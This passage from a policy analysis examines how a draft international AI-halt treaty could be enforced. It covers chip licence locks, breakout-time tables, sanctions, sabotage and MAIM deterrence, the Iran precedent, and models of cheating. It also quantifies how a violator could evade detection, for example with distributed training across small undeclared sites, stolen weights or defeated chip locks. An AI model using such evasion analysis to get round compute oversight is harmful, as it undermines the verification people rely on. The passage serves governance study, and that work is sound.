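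A treaty could also list in advance the only grounds for refusing a licence, but the chip could not enforce that list because it can only check whether a signature is valid. Longer licences would give weak states more practical protection, because they would have time to protest before their chips stopped. With 11 days of licensed use left, Malaysia's 1,000 H100s could not reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but they could pass the post-training limit in 28 hours. Petrie's main design also does not let owners stockpile licences.

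The draft's articles provide no independent appeal, which seems a serious omission. Another clause, which lets the head of the Technical Body change the compute thresholds immediately in an emergency, suggests a remedy. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Halt orders could also lapse unless extended by a panel that excludes the accuser and the accused. The panel would need to decide by majority, because a guilty state's chips would restart if it could not agree.

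The draft also provides no compensation for mistaken halts. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, losing 1,000 H100s for 30 days would cost Malaysia $1.8 million, plus any harm from the lost service. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if a state abuses its right to request an inspection, the council considers whether that state should bear some of the cost. A similar rule might discourage careless accusations, although nobody could easily make the United States or China pay.

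### Monitoring by authoritarian governments

A halt could also give governments more power over their own people. The treaty would require governments to register large clusters, monitor their use, and track researchers who have worked on restricted topics. A government could use the same powers to find out which companies serve its critics, or to shut off an opposition group's computing and call it treaty enforcement. Some verification methods would require operators to hand over samples of users' chatbot conversations.

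Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarian governments could misuse parts of their agreement, but they argue that carrying on without one is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little to stop them from making their rule permanent. A halt would leave time to create better institutions first. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear sites and restricts nuclear research. To limit abuse, they suggest multilateral controls, narrowly defined powers and transparency.

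How convincing this argument is depends on how likely it seems that a few people could soon build and control a superintelligence. Someone who doubts that would be accepting a definite increase in state power to prevent something they think unlikely. The comparison with American practice is also little comfort to people in countries where courts and newspapers cannot challenge the government.

The draft would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, far more than a typical dissident or small newspaper would own. But its protections for individuals mainly serve to enforce the treaty. Whistleblowers get asylum for reporting violations of the agreement or other serious risks of human extinction, and it is unclear whether that would cover someone who revealed that a government was using chip inspections to spy on journalists. When American and Chinese officials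 interview researchers, the researcher's own government may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. In an authoritarian country, that would make it dangerous for the researcher to mention a secret project or an abuse of the monitoring system.

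## What could be done if a state refused to halt?

If a state refuses to stop its chips, other states have to respond before it finishes what it is doing. The time they have, called the breakout time, starts when the state openly breaks the rules or others discover the violation. It depends on how many chips the state has and on the agreement's limit. The table instead gives the time from the start of a run, again assuming H100s working on 8-bit numbers at 50 percent utilisation.

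| Limit on a training run | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 28 hours | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 12 days | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 117 days | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.2 years | 117 days | 12 days |

If the Executive Council called for a challenge inspection under the MIRI draft, an operator with about 11,700 H100s could begin a banned run at once and finish it before the 24-hour deadline for letting inspectors in. If the accusing state first asked for an explanation, which can take five days, about 1,950 H100s would be enough. Sanctions are slower still. If they took six months to change a government's mind, which would be quick, the largest hidden cluster that left enough time would be:

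limit ÷ (speed of one chip × response time) = 10²⁴ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 15.7 million seconds) ≈ 64 H100s

With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the same calculation gives about 64,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that anyone could rule out a well-concealed facility of 10,000 or more, so the parties to a strict agreement cannot count on sanctions to interrupt a run. They have to deter the run beforehand or act on earlier violations, such as an undeclared cluster.

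A model that passes a compute limit is not necessarily dangerous, so a low limit could give other governments time to respond. By mid-2025 developers had already trained dozens of models above 10²⁴ FLOP. If a dangerous model needed 10²⁷ FLOP, a violator with 100,000 H100s would have to keep training for nearly four months after crossing a 10²⁴ limit. A ban that began at 10²⁷ would not provide that time, although a lower threshold for monitoring could still give some warning.

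The parties can also save time by agreeing in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow, as Daley's article in War on the Rocks recommends. Otherwise they would have to negotiate a response while the chips were running.

### Who is refusing?

A company that defies its own government is the easiest case. The government can fine it, prosecute its managers or cut its power, if national law allows. Other states mainly need to check that the government has acted. If the government protects the company instead, the dispute becomes one between states.

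When a member cheats in secret, the hard part is finding the chips and establishing how they are being used. The government still wants to look compliant, so it may answer questions and admit inspectors. A member that openly defies the agreement no longer pretends to comply, and other states have to make it stop or persuade it that continuing isn't worthwhile.

A state that never joined the agreement has not accepted inspections, so the coalition may know much less about what chips it already has. The coalition can still deny it new chips from the beginning.

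| Response | Company defying its government | Member cheating in secret | Member defying openly | State that never joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines, arrests and power cuts at home | Yes | No | No | Only if its government helps |
| Consultation and inspection | Seldom needed | Yes | Only if it cooperates | Only by invitation |
| Ending cloud access and chip supplies | Yes | After discovery | Yes | Yes, from the start |
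| Withholding usage licences | Yes, for locked chips | Yes, for locked chips | Until it defeats the locks | Only if it has locked chips |
| Sanctions | Seldom needed | After discovery | Yes | Yes |
| Sabotage or military force | Not needed | After discovery | As a last resort | As a last resort |

### Consultation and inspection

Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, a member with a concern about another state notifies that state, the head of the Technical Body and the Executive Council. An explanation is due within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Scher and colleagues chose the shorter deadline because AI development moves quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

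If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Council to help or to order an inspection. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", the draft's term for measures that include sabotage and military force.

Consultation takes little effort, is unlikely to escalate, and is the best way to deal with honest mistakes, such as a university not realising its cluster was large enough to need declaring. But a guilty state can use the five days to hide evidence or finish a run. If that state is the United States or China, it can also veto both the inspection and the finding.

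### Cutting off computing and chips

If a state rents its computing, the fastest way to stop it is for the cloud company to suspend its account, which the company can do within minutes. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Carnegie also notes, in a separate analysis of cloud access, that letting Chinese companies rent American computing preserves leverage for later. The United States could use this leverage only once or twice, because customers who feared another cut-off would buy their own chips or find another supplier.

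The main drawbacks of suspending a customer are lost sales and interruptions to lawful work. The risk of escalation is fairly low because nobody enters another country or damages anything there. However, a government might well retaliate against the cloud company's other business.

Refusing to sell new chips works much more slowly. It prevents a violator from expanding, but the violator can keep using its existing chips for several years while they gradually wear out. A state that made its own chips would suffer less. It could also restrict its own exports in return, as China has done with rare earths during trade disputes with the United States.

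Withholding usage licences would disable chips that a state already had, in days instead of years. It would also stop hospitals and businesses from using those chips, unless the system could license them separately. A government would probably see this as more hostile than a refusal to sell, because foreigners would be disabling property it had paid for. It would also have a strong incentive to break the locks that enforce the licences before announcing its defiance. This is hypothetical for now, because no AI chip has a working lock of this kind.

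### Sanctions

Sanctions are meant to change a government's decision by penalising defiance. The MIRI draft mentions trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. MIRI also suggests that members ban imports of AI services from states outside the agreement, which would deny those states some of the profit from ignoring the rules.

The cost of sanctions depends mostly on the target. A coalition led by the United States and China could probably put severe pressure on a small state that depended on trade with both. Sanctions by one of the two against the other would hurt both economies and many others, and either could veto UN Security Council action. Sanctions are less likely than an attack to start a war, but a government under growing pressure might try to finish its AI project sooner.

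### Sabotage and military force

Article XII allows any member to take Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the draft's rules, or is about to. These actions include cyber operations, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. They must be "necessary and proportionate" and a last resort. Except in an emergency, a state should try milder measures such as sanctions first.

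The state taking action must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It may not annex territory or try to replace the target state's government. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, when the target state verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips, or when the acting state itself decides that the threat is over. Other members promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression.

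Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think a clear threat deters better than an implied one, and because written conditions may prevent abuse. But several of the conditions are weak:

- Article II presumes that AI development which breaks the draft's limits without authorisation is aimed at superintelligence. A training run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore meet the first test for an attack, leaving "necessary and proportionate" as the main protection.
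- Large clusters can break the limit within hours, so a state could describe almost any serious case as an emergency and skip the milder steps.
- The Council reviews an attack only afterwards. The United States and China could each veto a finding against itself.
- A state outside the agreement has not promised to refrain from retaliating, and a member whose data centres were on fire might not keep its promise.

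The draft also relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers deny that it permits attacks on a danger that is still developing. Members could agree among themselves to read it more broadly, but they could not impose that reading on other states.

Covert sabotage costs less than open attack, and the attacker can deny it, which may let both governments avoid a public confrontation. But it can fail, damage systems other than its target, or lead the victim to blame the wrong country. Military force is more certain to destroy a known building, but it would probably kill people and could start a war, a danger that is greatest between nuclear powers. If the United States' veto prevents the Council from acting against it, the main remedy left in the draft is for China or another member to act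 alone.

An attack may not stop the project either. Suppose a state has 1 million H100s and attackers destroy 90 percent of them. The remaining 100,000 could still pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and 10²⁷ in about four months. The government could also take over chips used for other work and assign them all to the AI project. An attack would delay the project, but someone would still have to find and monitor the surviving chips.

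Scher and colleagues point out that gathering chips into declared data centres makes them easier to disable, which should discourage a breakout. Gathering them might also give a nervous government a reason to keep some chips elsewhere.

### Can the threat of sabotage prevent a dangerous project?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could keep states from trying to build superintelligence. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. The argument has five steps.

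1. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival could control it. With control, the rival might gain lasting dominance over everyone else. Without it, the AI system might cause a catastrophe that crossed borders.
2. Other states would notice the project, because it would need large data centres that satellites can see.
3. They could disable it, by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missile strikes.
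4. They would be willing to do so, because waiting would seem more dangerous than acting.
5. A government that expected this would see little point in starting such a project.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer MAIM as an alternative to a voluntary moratorium. They think military leaders want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that a treaty without verification or the threat of force would be "toothless". The MIRI draft includes both, so the two proposals are closer than they first appear. The main difference is that the draft would stop everyone at a written limit and treat force as a fallback, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage from the start.

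The second step has drawn much of the criticism. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a key assumption, that rivals can both monitor and interrupt some stage of AI progress, and that interrupting it would prevent smarter-than-human AI. Satellites can detect a data centre, but not whether a research team inside has found a much better training method. Even if a project is visible, rivals might have little time to act once they recognise the danger.

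In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails, partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line. AI progress is more gradual, so a government might not know which advance would lead its rival to attack, and the rival might not know either. A compute limit in a treaty would at least set a clear line, though it might be far from the point of real danger.

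The third step requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep their models away from terrorists and other private groups, but insecure enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better defences could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks impractical. States would then have only missile strikes to threaten, which would be dangerously unstable.

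The fourth step is the hardest to test. A leader might risk war to prevent certain domination, but the evidence would probably be uncertain, and advisers would disagree about how close the rival was. The rival might also doubt the threat and carry on.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a response to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja restate the theory largely as a prediction that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage a project that seemed about to endanger their survival, whether or not anyone had planned for it. They argue that the right stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney reads the original paper as predicting actual attacks, possibly including strikes on AI data centres' power supplies.

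The reply is a good reason to prepare for such a crisis, because governments may well consider sabotage even without a doctrine. It is a less convincing reason to expect stability, because states that are likely to attack could still misjudge the timing or wait until an attack was too late to matter.

### Iran

Scher and colleagues cite Iran as a clear modern example of protective action. Over more than twenty years, other governments have tried almost every step on the escalation ladder against it: inspection, sanctions, negotiation, sabotage and bombing.

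In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret site at Natanz for enriching uranium, which can produce fuel for power stations or, at much higher levels, material for bombs. IAEA inspectors visited the next year, and intelligence from other governments helped the agency investigate. The first UN sanctions came only in December 2006, and Iran did not accept a comprehensive agreement until July 2015. Between those dates, the United States and Israel reportedly used a cyberweapon called Stuxnet to destroy many of Iran's enrichment machines, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium.

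The 2015 agreement lifted most of the sanctions in return for closer inspection and limits on enrichment. Its negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, so that others would have time to respond. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. It reduced inspectors' access in 2021 and removed some of their cameras in 2022.

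Inspectors still detected a great deal. In 2023 the IAEA reported finding uranium particles in Iran enriched to almost 84 percent, close to the 90 percent usually used in weapons. By May 2025 it estimated that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. On 12 June the IAEA's governing board declared that Iran was breaking its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three of them, including the underground plant at Fordow.

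The attacks did serious damage, but they also made the programme harder to monitor. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency withdrew its remaining inspectors. Some returned in August, mainly to sites the attackers had not hit. UN sanctions came back into force in September. In November the IAEA still could not verify how much highly enriched uranium Iran had or where it was.

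Iran's case suggests that detecting a violation may not be enough to enforce a halt on AI compute. Inspectors reported Iran's uranium stockpile before the attack, but their warnings did not stop Iran from building it up, and after the attack they could no longer account for it. AI chips that survived an attack could also go missing, although a violator would need steady power and cooling to use them, whereas uranium can be stored in a tunnel.

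Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British forces bombed the country for obstructing inspections, and could not return for almost four years. In North Korea, inspectors demanded access in 1993 after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium. The government refused, eventually left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Severe sanctions since then have not persuaded it to disarm.

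These cases suggest that force and sanctions can delay a determined government, and sometimes bring it to negotiate, but seldom replace inspection for long. Other states also had years to try different approaches to nuclear programmes. A violator with a large AI cluster would leave them far less time than even the one-year margin in the Iran agreement.

### How likely does detection have to be?

The risk of detection can deter a state from cheating even if detection is not certain. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive when two countries have agreed to pause AI development. Either country can secretly resume development, but if the other discovers this in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up in an open race.

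Gan assigns a value to each outcome for a country:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both race openly | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

If *p* is the chance of discovery in time, cheating is worth 3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1.0 × *p* on average. Once *p* reaches 32 percent, cheating is worth no more than the 2.5 from cooperating. If the cheater needs 12 months to catch up with its rival, inspectors meet this threshold even if they would take 31 months on average to discover the cheating.

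However, 68 percent of attempts to cheat would still succeed. That rate might be tolerable for a trade agreement, but not for one meant to prevent a single catastrophic project. By Gan's formula, reducing that rate to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country in the example would pay for.

The time available also shrinks during the pause, because Gan assumes that computing capacity keeps doubling every six months. A secret programme launched two years into the pause would need 5.7 months to catch up. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs when this catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens after about 19 months. If the other country needs two months to restart after discovering the violation, that point comes earlier, in month 11. The MIRI draft could slow the decline in catch-up time, since it allows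 the Council to cap chip production.

Rivals have less time to respond to cheating when they are more evenly matched, because if they are level, a secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. Gan finds that an agreement between equal rivals can work only if a cheater would need at least 6.9 months to build a decisive lead.

Gan says the values are illustrative, so the dates are not forecasts. A more general result is that the threat to restart may not be believable. In one version of the model, an open race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, so the leading country would rather keep waiting than join the race, and its rival knows this. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research. Governments that joined the MIRI agreement because they thought superintelligence would kill everyone would have the same problem. They could hardly threaten to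 build it themselves, so they would depend more on sanctions, sabotage or force.

Petrie and colleagues report a simpler model. An agreement would be stable if fast detection kept a cheater's chance of winning the race to 75 percent or less, provided that governments saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in an uncoordinated race and did not consider victory more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. If defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, and keeping the agreement is worth 1, cheating at those limits is worth:

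0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

A state that cheated would therefore lose about as much as it gained. A leader who thought the danger was exaggerated, or who valued dominance much more highly, would still be tempted to cheat.

In the same model, cheating is all or nothing, and the agreement collapses as soon as anyone detects it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that real governments would face a range of suspicious acts, from refusing one inspection to training a forbidden model in a secret data centre. How they handled the minor cases could determine whether the agreement lasted. Responding to each with the strongest measure would quickly destroy the agreement, but ignoring them would show a cheater what it could do without being punished.

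### Could a coalition succeed without every state?

MIRI argues that a coalition could prevent dangerous projects elsewhere if it controlled AI chips, the factories that make them, and access to cloud computing. The supply chain is so narrow that a group including the United States, China and their close allies could make it almost impossible for anyone else to produce the most advanced chips. The chips that non-members already had would wear out. Inspectors in member states would check that nobody abroad was using the coalition's chips remotely for forbidden work.

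The draft would forbid members' citizens and companies from helping with banned research anywhere, including by funding it, teaching it or supplying equipment. MIRI also proposes encouraging states to join by offering them use of the coalition's computing for permitted purposes and by having richer members help poorer ones with the cost of monitoring. A country with few chips of its own might gain more from joining than from trying to compete.

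MIRI also describes how non-members could weaken the coalition. A few leading researchers might take their knowledge to a non-member state. A member might secretly send its forbidden research to a friendly country outside the agreement. Companies in member states could lose business to foreign rivals with fewer rules, and then lobby their governments to leave. If a non-member seemed close to superintelligence and members doubted they could stop it, some might abandon the agreement and join the race.

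Export controls also leave existing chips where they are. A non-member with 10,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, although it would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷. Three years may be long enough for the coalition to respond, if it knows about the chips and the state cannot find a more efficient method. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the cost of copying an AI capability falls once someone has demonstrated it, which gives more and more actors a reason to acquire it. In this model, export controls can delay the capability's spread but may not contain it permanently.

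Which states stay out matters more than how many. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the others, the next competitor might take a couple of years. A coalition missing either country would therefore be unlikely to work. A coalition missing only states with few chips would have a reasonable chance, at least at first. The Gulf states are a less certain case because they are using their money and energy supplies to attract AI developers.

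The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. The treaty can still count as a partial success despite these four exceptions, because it is widely credited with keeping the number of nuclear powers low. Scher and colleagues believe that one superintelligence built anywhere could be fatal, and by that standard an AI agreement would fail with even one exception.

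## How long could a halt hold as AI needs less compute?

Even a coalition of every state would become less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Barnett classifies this trend as almost impossible to reverse. Researchers would still know the better training methods even if a government confiscated their chips.

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today, and that the compute needed falls threefold a year. If a violator always trains for the same length of time, the number of chips it needs after *t* years is:

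chips needed = 100,000 ÷ 3ᵗ

The number falls to 10,000 after about two years and to 16 after about eight. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite searches begin to miss facilities at 10,000, even if nobody has tried to hide them. The MIRI draft would let anyone keep a cluster of up to 16 without monitoring. Other states would therefore probably notice the violator's data centre during the first two years. Over the next six, the violator could use a smaller and more ordinary building each year. After that, it could lawfully own all the hardware it needed, although using it for this purpose would still be illegal.

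Both dates come sooner if a violator is willing to train for longer. With four times the training time, it needs a quarter of the chips, so it can wait about 15 months less.

Better chips also let a violator run the same number of H100-equivalents, the unit used in the count above, in a smaller building with a lower electricity bill. Counting in this unit can miss growth in what chips can do. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown only 2.6-fold. A treaty register that counted only arithmetic would have missed much of the growth in agent capacity.

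### How fast are compute needs falling?

An older estimate is that the training compute needed for a given level of AI performance falls about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three such figures. Epoch AI had found that the requirement halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, estimated about threefold.

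The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the compute needed to run models, not to train them. They used the prices charged for models with published weights. Any company can offer these models, so competition should keep prices near cost. They then removed the effect of falling hardware prices.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that the training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, when better data is counted along with better algorithms. For each capability level on a common index, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line through the models that reached that level with the least compute to date. The median line shows the requirement falling about 16-fold a year.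 The headline figure of 60 is less reliable because it comes from an average that uses subjective weights for different capability levels.

How long a treaty's compute ceiling would hold depends heavily on which rate is used. The last column shows the time until the result of a 10²⁷ FLOP training run, about the size of recent frontier runs, could be matched within the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP.

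| Yearly fall in compute needed | From 100,000 H100s to 10,000 | From 100,000 H100s to 16 | From 10²⁷ FLOP to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 8 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 3.8 years | 3 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 3.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 2.1 years | 1.7 years |

MIRI's figure measures how quickly developers catch up with a capability that already exists. Catching up is easier than going first, partly because developers can train a small model on a larger one's output. The faster rates therefore seem more relevant if the dangerous capability exists when the halt begins, but the slower rates may be more accurate if no existing model has it, since a violator would have nothing to copy.

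There is also evidence that efficiency improves at different rates at different scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that an improvement might double efficiency in a training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP but multiply it by a thousand in one of 10²⁵ FLOP. It cites a 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which concluded that a few scale-dependent algorithms account for the vast majority of the apparent progress in pre-training. If so, someone with 16 chips has gained much less from recent research than a frontier company, and the table's figures for later years are too pessimistic.

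A halt might also slow the research that undermines it. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team from the University of Chicago reports that the largest algorithmic advances of the past needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, so researchers could not simply discover them on small models and scale them up. The MIRI draft would ban experiments above 10²⁴ FLOP. This is a reason for optimism, but the evidence comes from a literature review and some small tests, and it concerns advances made mostly by people. AI agents that can run thousands of low-compute experiments may find a different kind of improvement.

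### Training spread over many sites

Chips that train one model together normally need very fast links, because they combine their gradients after every step. A family of methods called DiLoCo, which began at Google DeepMind, avoids most of this traffic. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it independently for many steps, often dozens or hundreds. It then sends the other sites only the overall change in its weights, usually compressed. The sites average their changes, update their copies and repeat the process.

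In May 2025 the company Prime Intellect used computers scattered around the world for reinforcement learning on a model with 32 billion parameters, or weights. Among the largest published runs over the ordinary internet is Covenant-72B, which Joel Lidin and colleagues described in 2026. It has 72 billion parameters, and the participants trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to:

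6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

The chips spent about 94 percent of the time computing instead of waiting for data, so distance slowed them very little. Google DeepMind trained a smaller model, with 12 billion parameters, across four regions of the United States in 2026, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. That is well below the 25 gigabits per second at which the MIRI draft counts linked machines as one cluster. The draft would still have counted these chips as one cluster because they worked on the same job, but inspectors would first have to know about the job.

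Whether distributed training threatens detection depends almost entirely on the treaty's compute limit. Covenant-72B used about a two-thousandth of the compute in a frontier run of 10²⁷ FLOP. To reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months at the same efficiency, a violator would need some 6,000 sites of 16 H100s each. Buying the chips would leave records, and thousands of people might know about the project. But reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time would take only six sites, each too small to require declaration. Distributed training is therefore already a problem for the MIRI draft, though it is still a distant one for a treaty aimed at frontier runs.

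A cap on memory helps somewhat. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a site with the draft's maximum of 1,280 gigabytes could train a model of up to about 80 billion parameters. A violator could get around the cap by using less precise numbers or splitting the model across sites, but both make training harder. Barnett also suggests having internet providers look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but concedes that a competent adversary might disguise them.

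### Published models and home computers

Someone who starts from a published model can skip most of the training. The draft's lower limit on post-training, 10²³ FLOP, is meant for this case, but the compute needed for a given modification will presumably fall too. If a modification takes 10²⁵ FLOP today and that amount falls threefold a year, it would drop below the limit in just over four years.

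Some improvements need no further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can match frontier models if its operator uses more compute for inference, by sampling many answers and picking the best, letting the model reason at length, combining several models, or running the model as an agent. A limit on training does not prevent this. However, the operator has to pay for the extra compute on every hard question, and Barnett points out that a dangerous amount of inference might be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. The inspectors would then need to look at what the model was being asked to do, which a limit on training gives them no reason to do.

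Recalling a dangerous model is almost impossible, partly because developers save many copies of the weights during training and spread them over many chips. Barnett adds that a developer could secretly extract the weights even from secure hardware.

Home computers would be the last machines to become powerful enough. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, a task that now takes 100,000 H100s would fit on a single home computer after 11 to 13 years, since an H100 has only 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers. At 60-fold a year, it would take a little over three years. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible by then. Well before that point, inspectors would have to worry about groups of gaming PCs, which no proposal offers a good way to find. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis.

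### Lowering the limits

The simplest response is to lower the limits as algorithms improve, which the MIRI draft allows. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, the training ceiling would have to fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 10²² in four years to keep that capability out of reach. The draft currently does not require people to report runs below 10²² FLOP. The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to one in two and a half years.

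Inspectors can still monitor a declared data centre when the compute limits fall, because they already watch every chip in it. But university departments and ordinary offices would eventually have enough compute to break the rules. Each reduction would also ban some uses that had been lawful. Governments would probably lose patience with these reductions long before reaching the technical limit.

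### Restricting research

Restricting research would slow the fall in how much compute AI needs. If a ban cut the rate from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the fall from 100,000 H100s to 10,000 would take nearly six years instead of two, and the fall from 100,000 to 16 would take more than twenty. Barnett expects that some restrictions would be necessary for a halt to last more than a few months.

Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence and research that would make the treaty harder to verify, such as better distributed training. They would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. Barnett and colleagues rate readiness as high for tracking important researchers, but only medium for defining the forbidden research and for monitoring researchers' computers.

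Defining which research to restrict is a serious difficulty. Work on training a medical model with less compute might also help somebody train a dangerous one, and a regulator would have to decide whether to allow the work before the researcher knew what it would find. A state would also have trouble proving that its military had no secret programme. Barnett sees one advantage for inspectors, which is that few people can currently advance the frontier, so others might notice if several of them disappeared into a government laboratory.

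AI systems that do research would remove that advantage. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers running classifiers on all inputs and outputs of AI models, including users' prompts, to catch forbidden research. Inference needs so few chips that this scanning would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. It could not cover a secret data centre, where a violator could discover better algorithms and use them. It would also mean official scanning of everyone's conversations with AI models, which many people would find harder to accept than data centre inspections. A milder measure on Barnett and colleagues' list is to ban such research in the rules that developers train their models to follow.

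### Limiting the supply of chips

The remaining option is to stop the world's stock of chips from growing. This is easier to enforce than a research ban because only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines and only three make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. A further stage, advanced packaging, joins the memory and processor so closely that they work almost as one chip. Koopmanschap and Barten report that TSMC dominates packaging and that no other company matches its scale or yield. Closing any one of these stages would stop production of today's leading AI chips.

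Barnett and colleagues propose a worldwide moratorium on producing AI chips. The idea appeals because each side would only have to check that certain factories were closed, using satellite images and electricity readings, and would not need to know what anyone was computing. They even think one state might impose it alone as a last resort. *We need a hardware moratorium now* makes a similar case in blunter terms: "it is easy to hide a datacenter, hard to hide a silicon fab". (A fab is a chip factory.)

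In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that AI compute would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, and argued that the hardware needed for dangerous AI might not exist yet. They suggested that a moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps without any rules on existing chips or research. This looks too hopeful. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of 3.5 billion over twenty years. Even if dangerous AI required a thousand times more compute than anyone now has, better algorithms would close that gap in a little over six years at that rate. The moratorium could last for decades only if algorithmic progress nearly stopped. A shortage of compute might encourage that but would hardly guarantee it.

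A production limit would do more for the balance between rivals. In Gan's model, the growth of compute limits a two-country pause to about 19 months. Joint safety research that both sides can verify extends this to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32. A production limit would address the growth of compute directly, but the chip industry would lose its most profitable product, and everyone who uses AI would have to share a stock of chips that was gradually wearing out.

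### The hardwired pause

Fithian, Holliday and their co-authors published a plan in October 2026 that is meant to avoid that cost. Factories would switch to making inference-only chips, so companies could keep selling AI services, and even expand them, while training stopped for about ten years.

A chip can be limited to inference because training involves work that inference does not. In training, chips run data forward through the model, work backwards through it to calculate how each weight should change, and then overwrite the weights. Holliday explains in Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict the last two steps, and could also block any model that had not passed safety standards.

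The strictest version builds one model's weights permanently into the silicon, as the Canadian company Taalas already does with its HC1 chip. *Hardwired* reports that the HC1 contains an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, draws about 200 watts, and writes about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200. Taalas had 25 employees and had spent only $30 million on development when it launched the chip (The Next Platform, 2026), so the technology seems within reach of larger firms. Frontier models are much bigger, though, and at the same density a model with a trillion parameters would fill about 125 of these chips.

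The HC1 also needs no high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. This could make a pause easier to police, because a treaty could shut down or ration both without stopping the production of chips like the HC1. Inspectors would then have good reason to be suspicious of a factory that packages processors with high-bandwidth memory.

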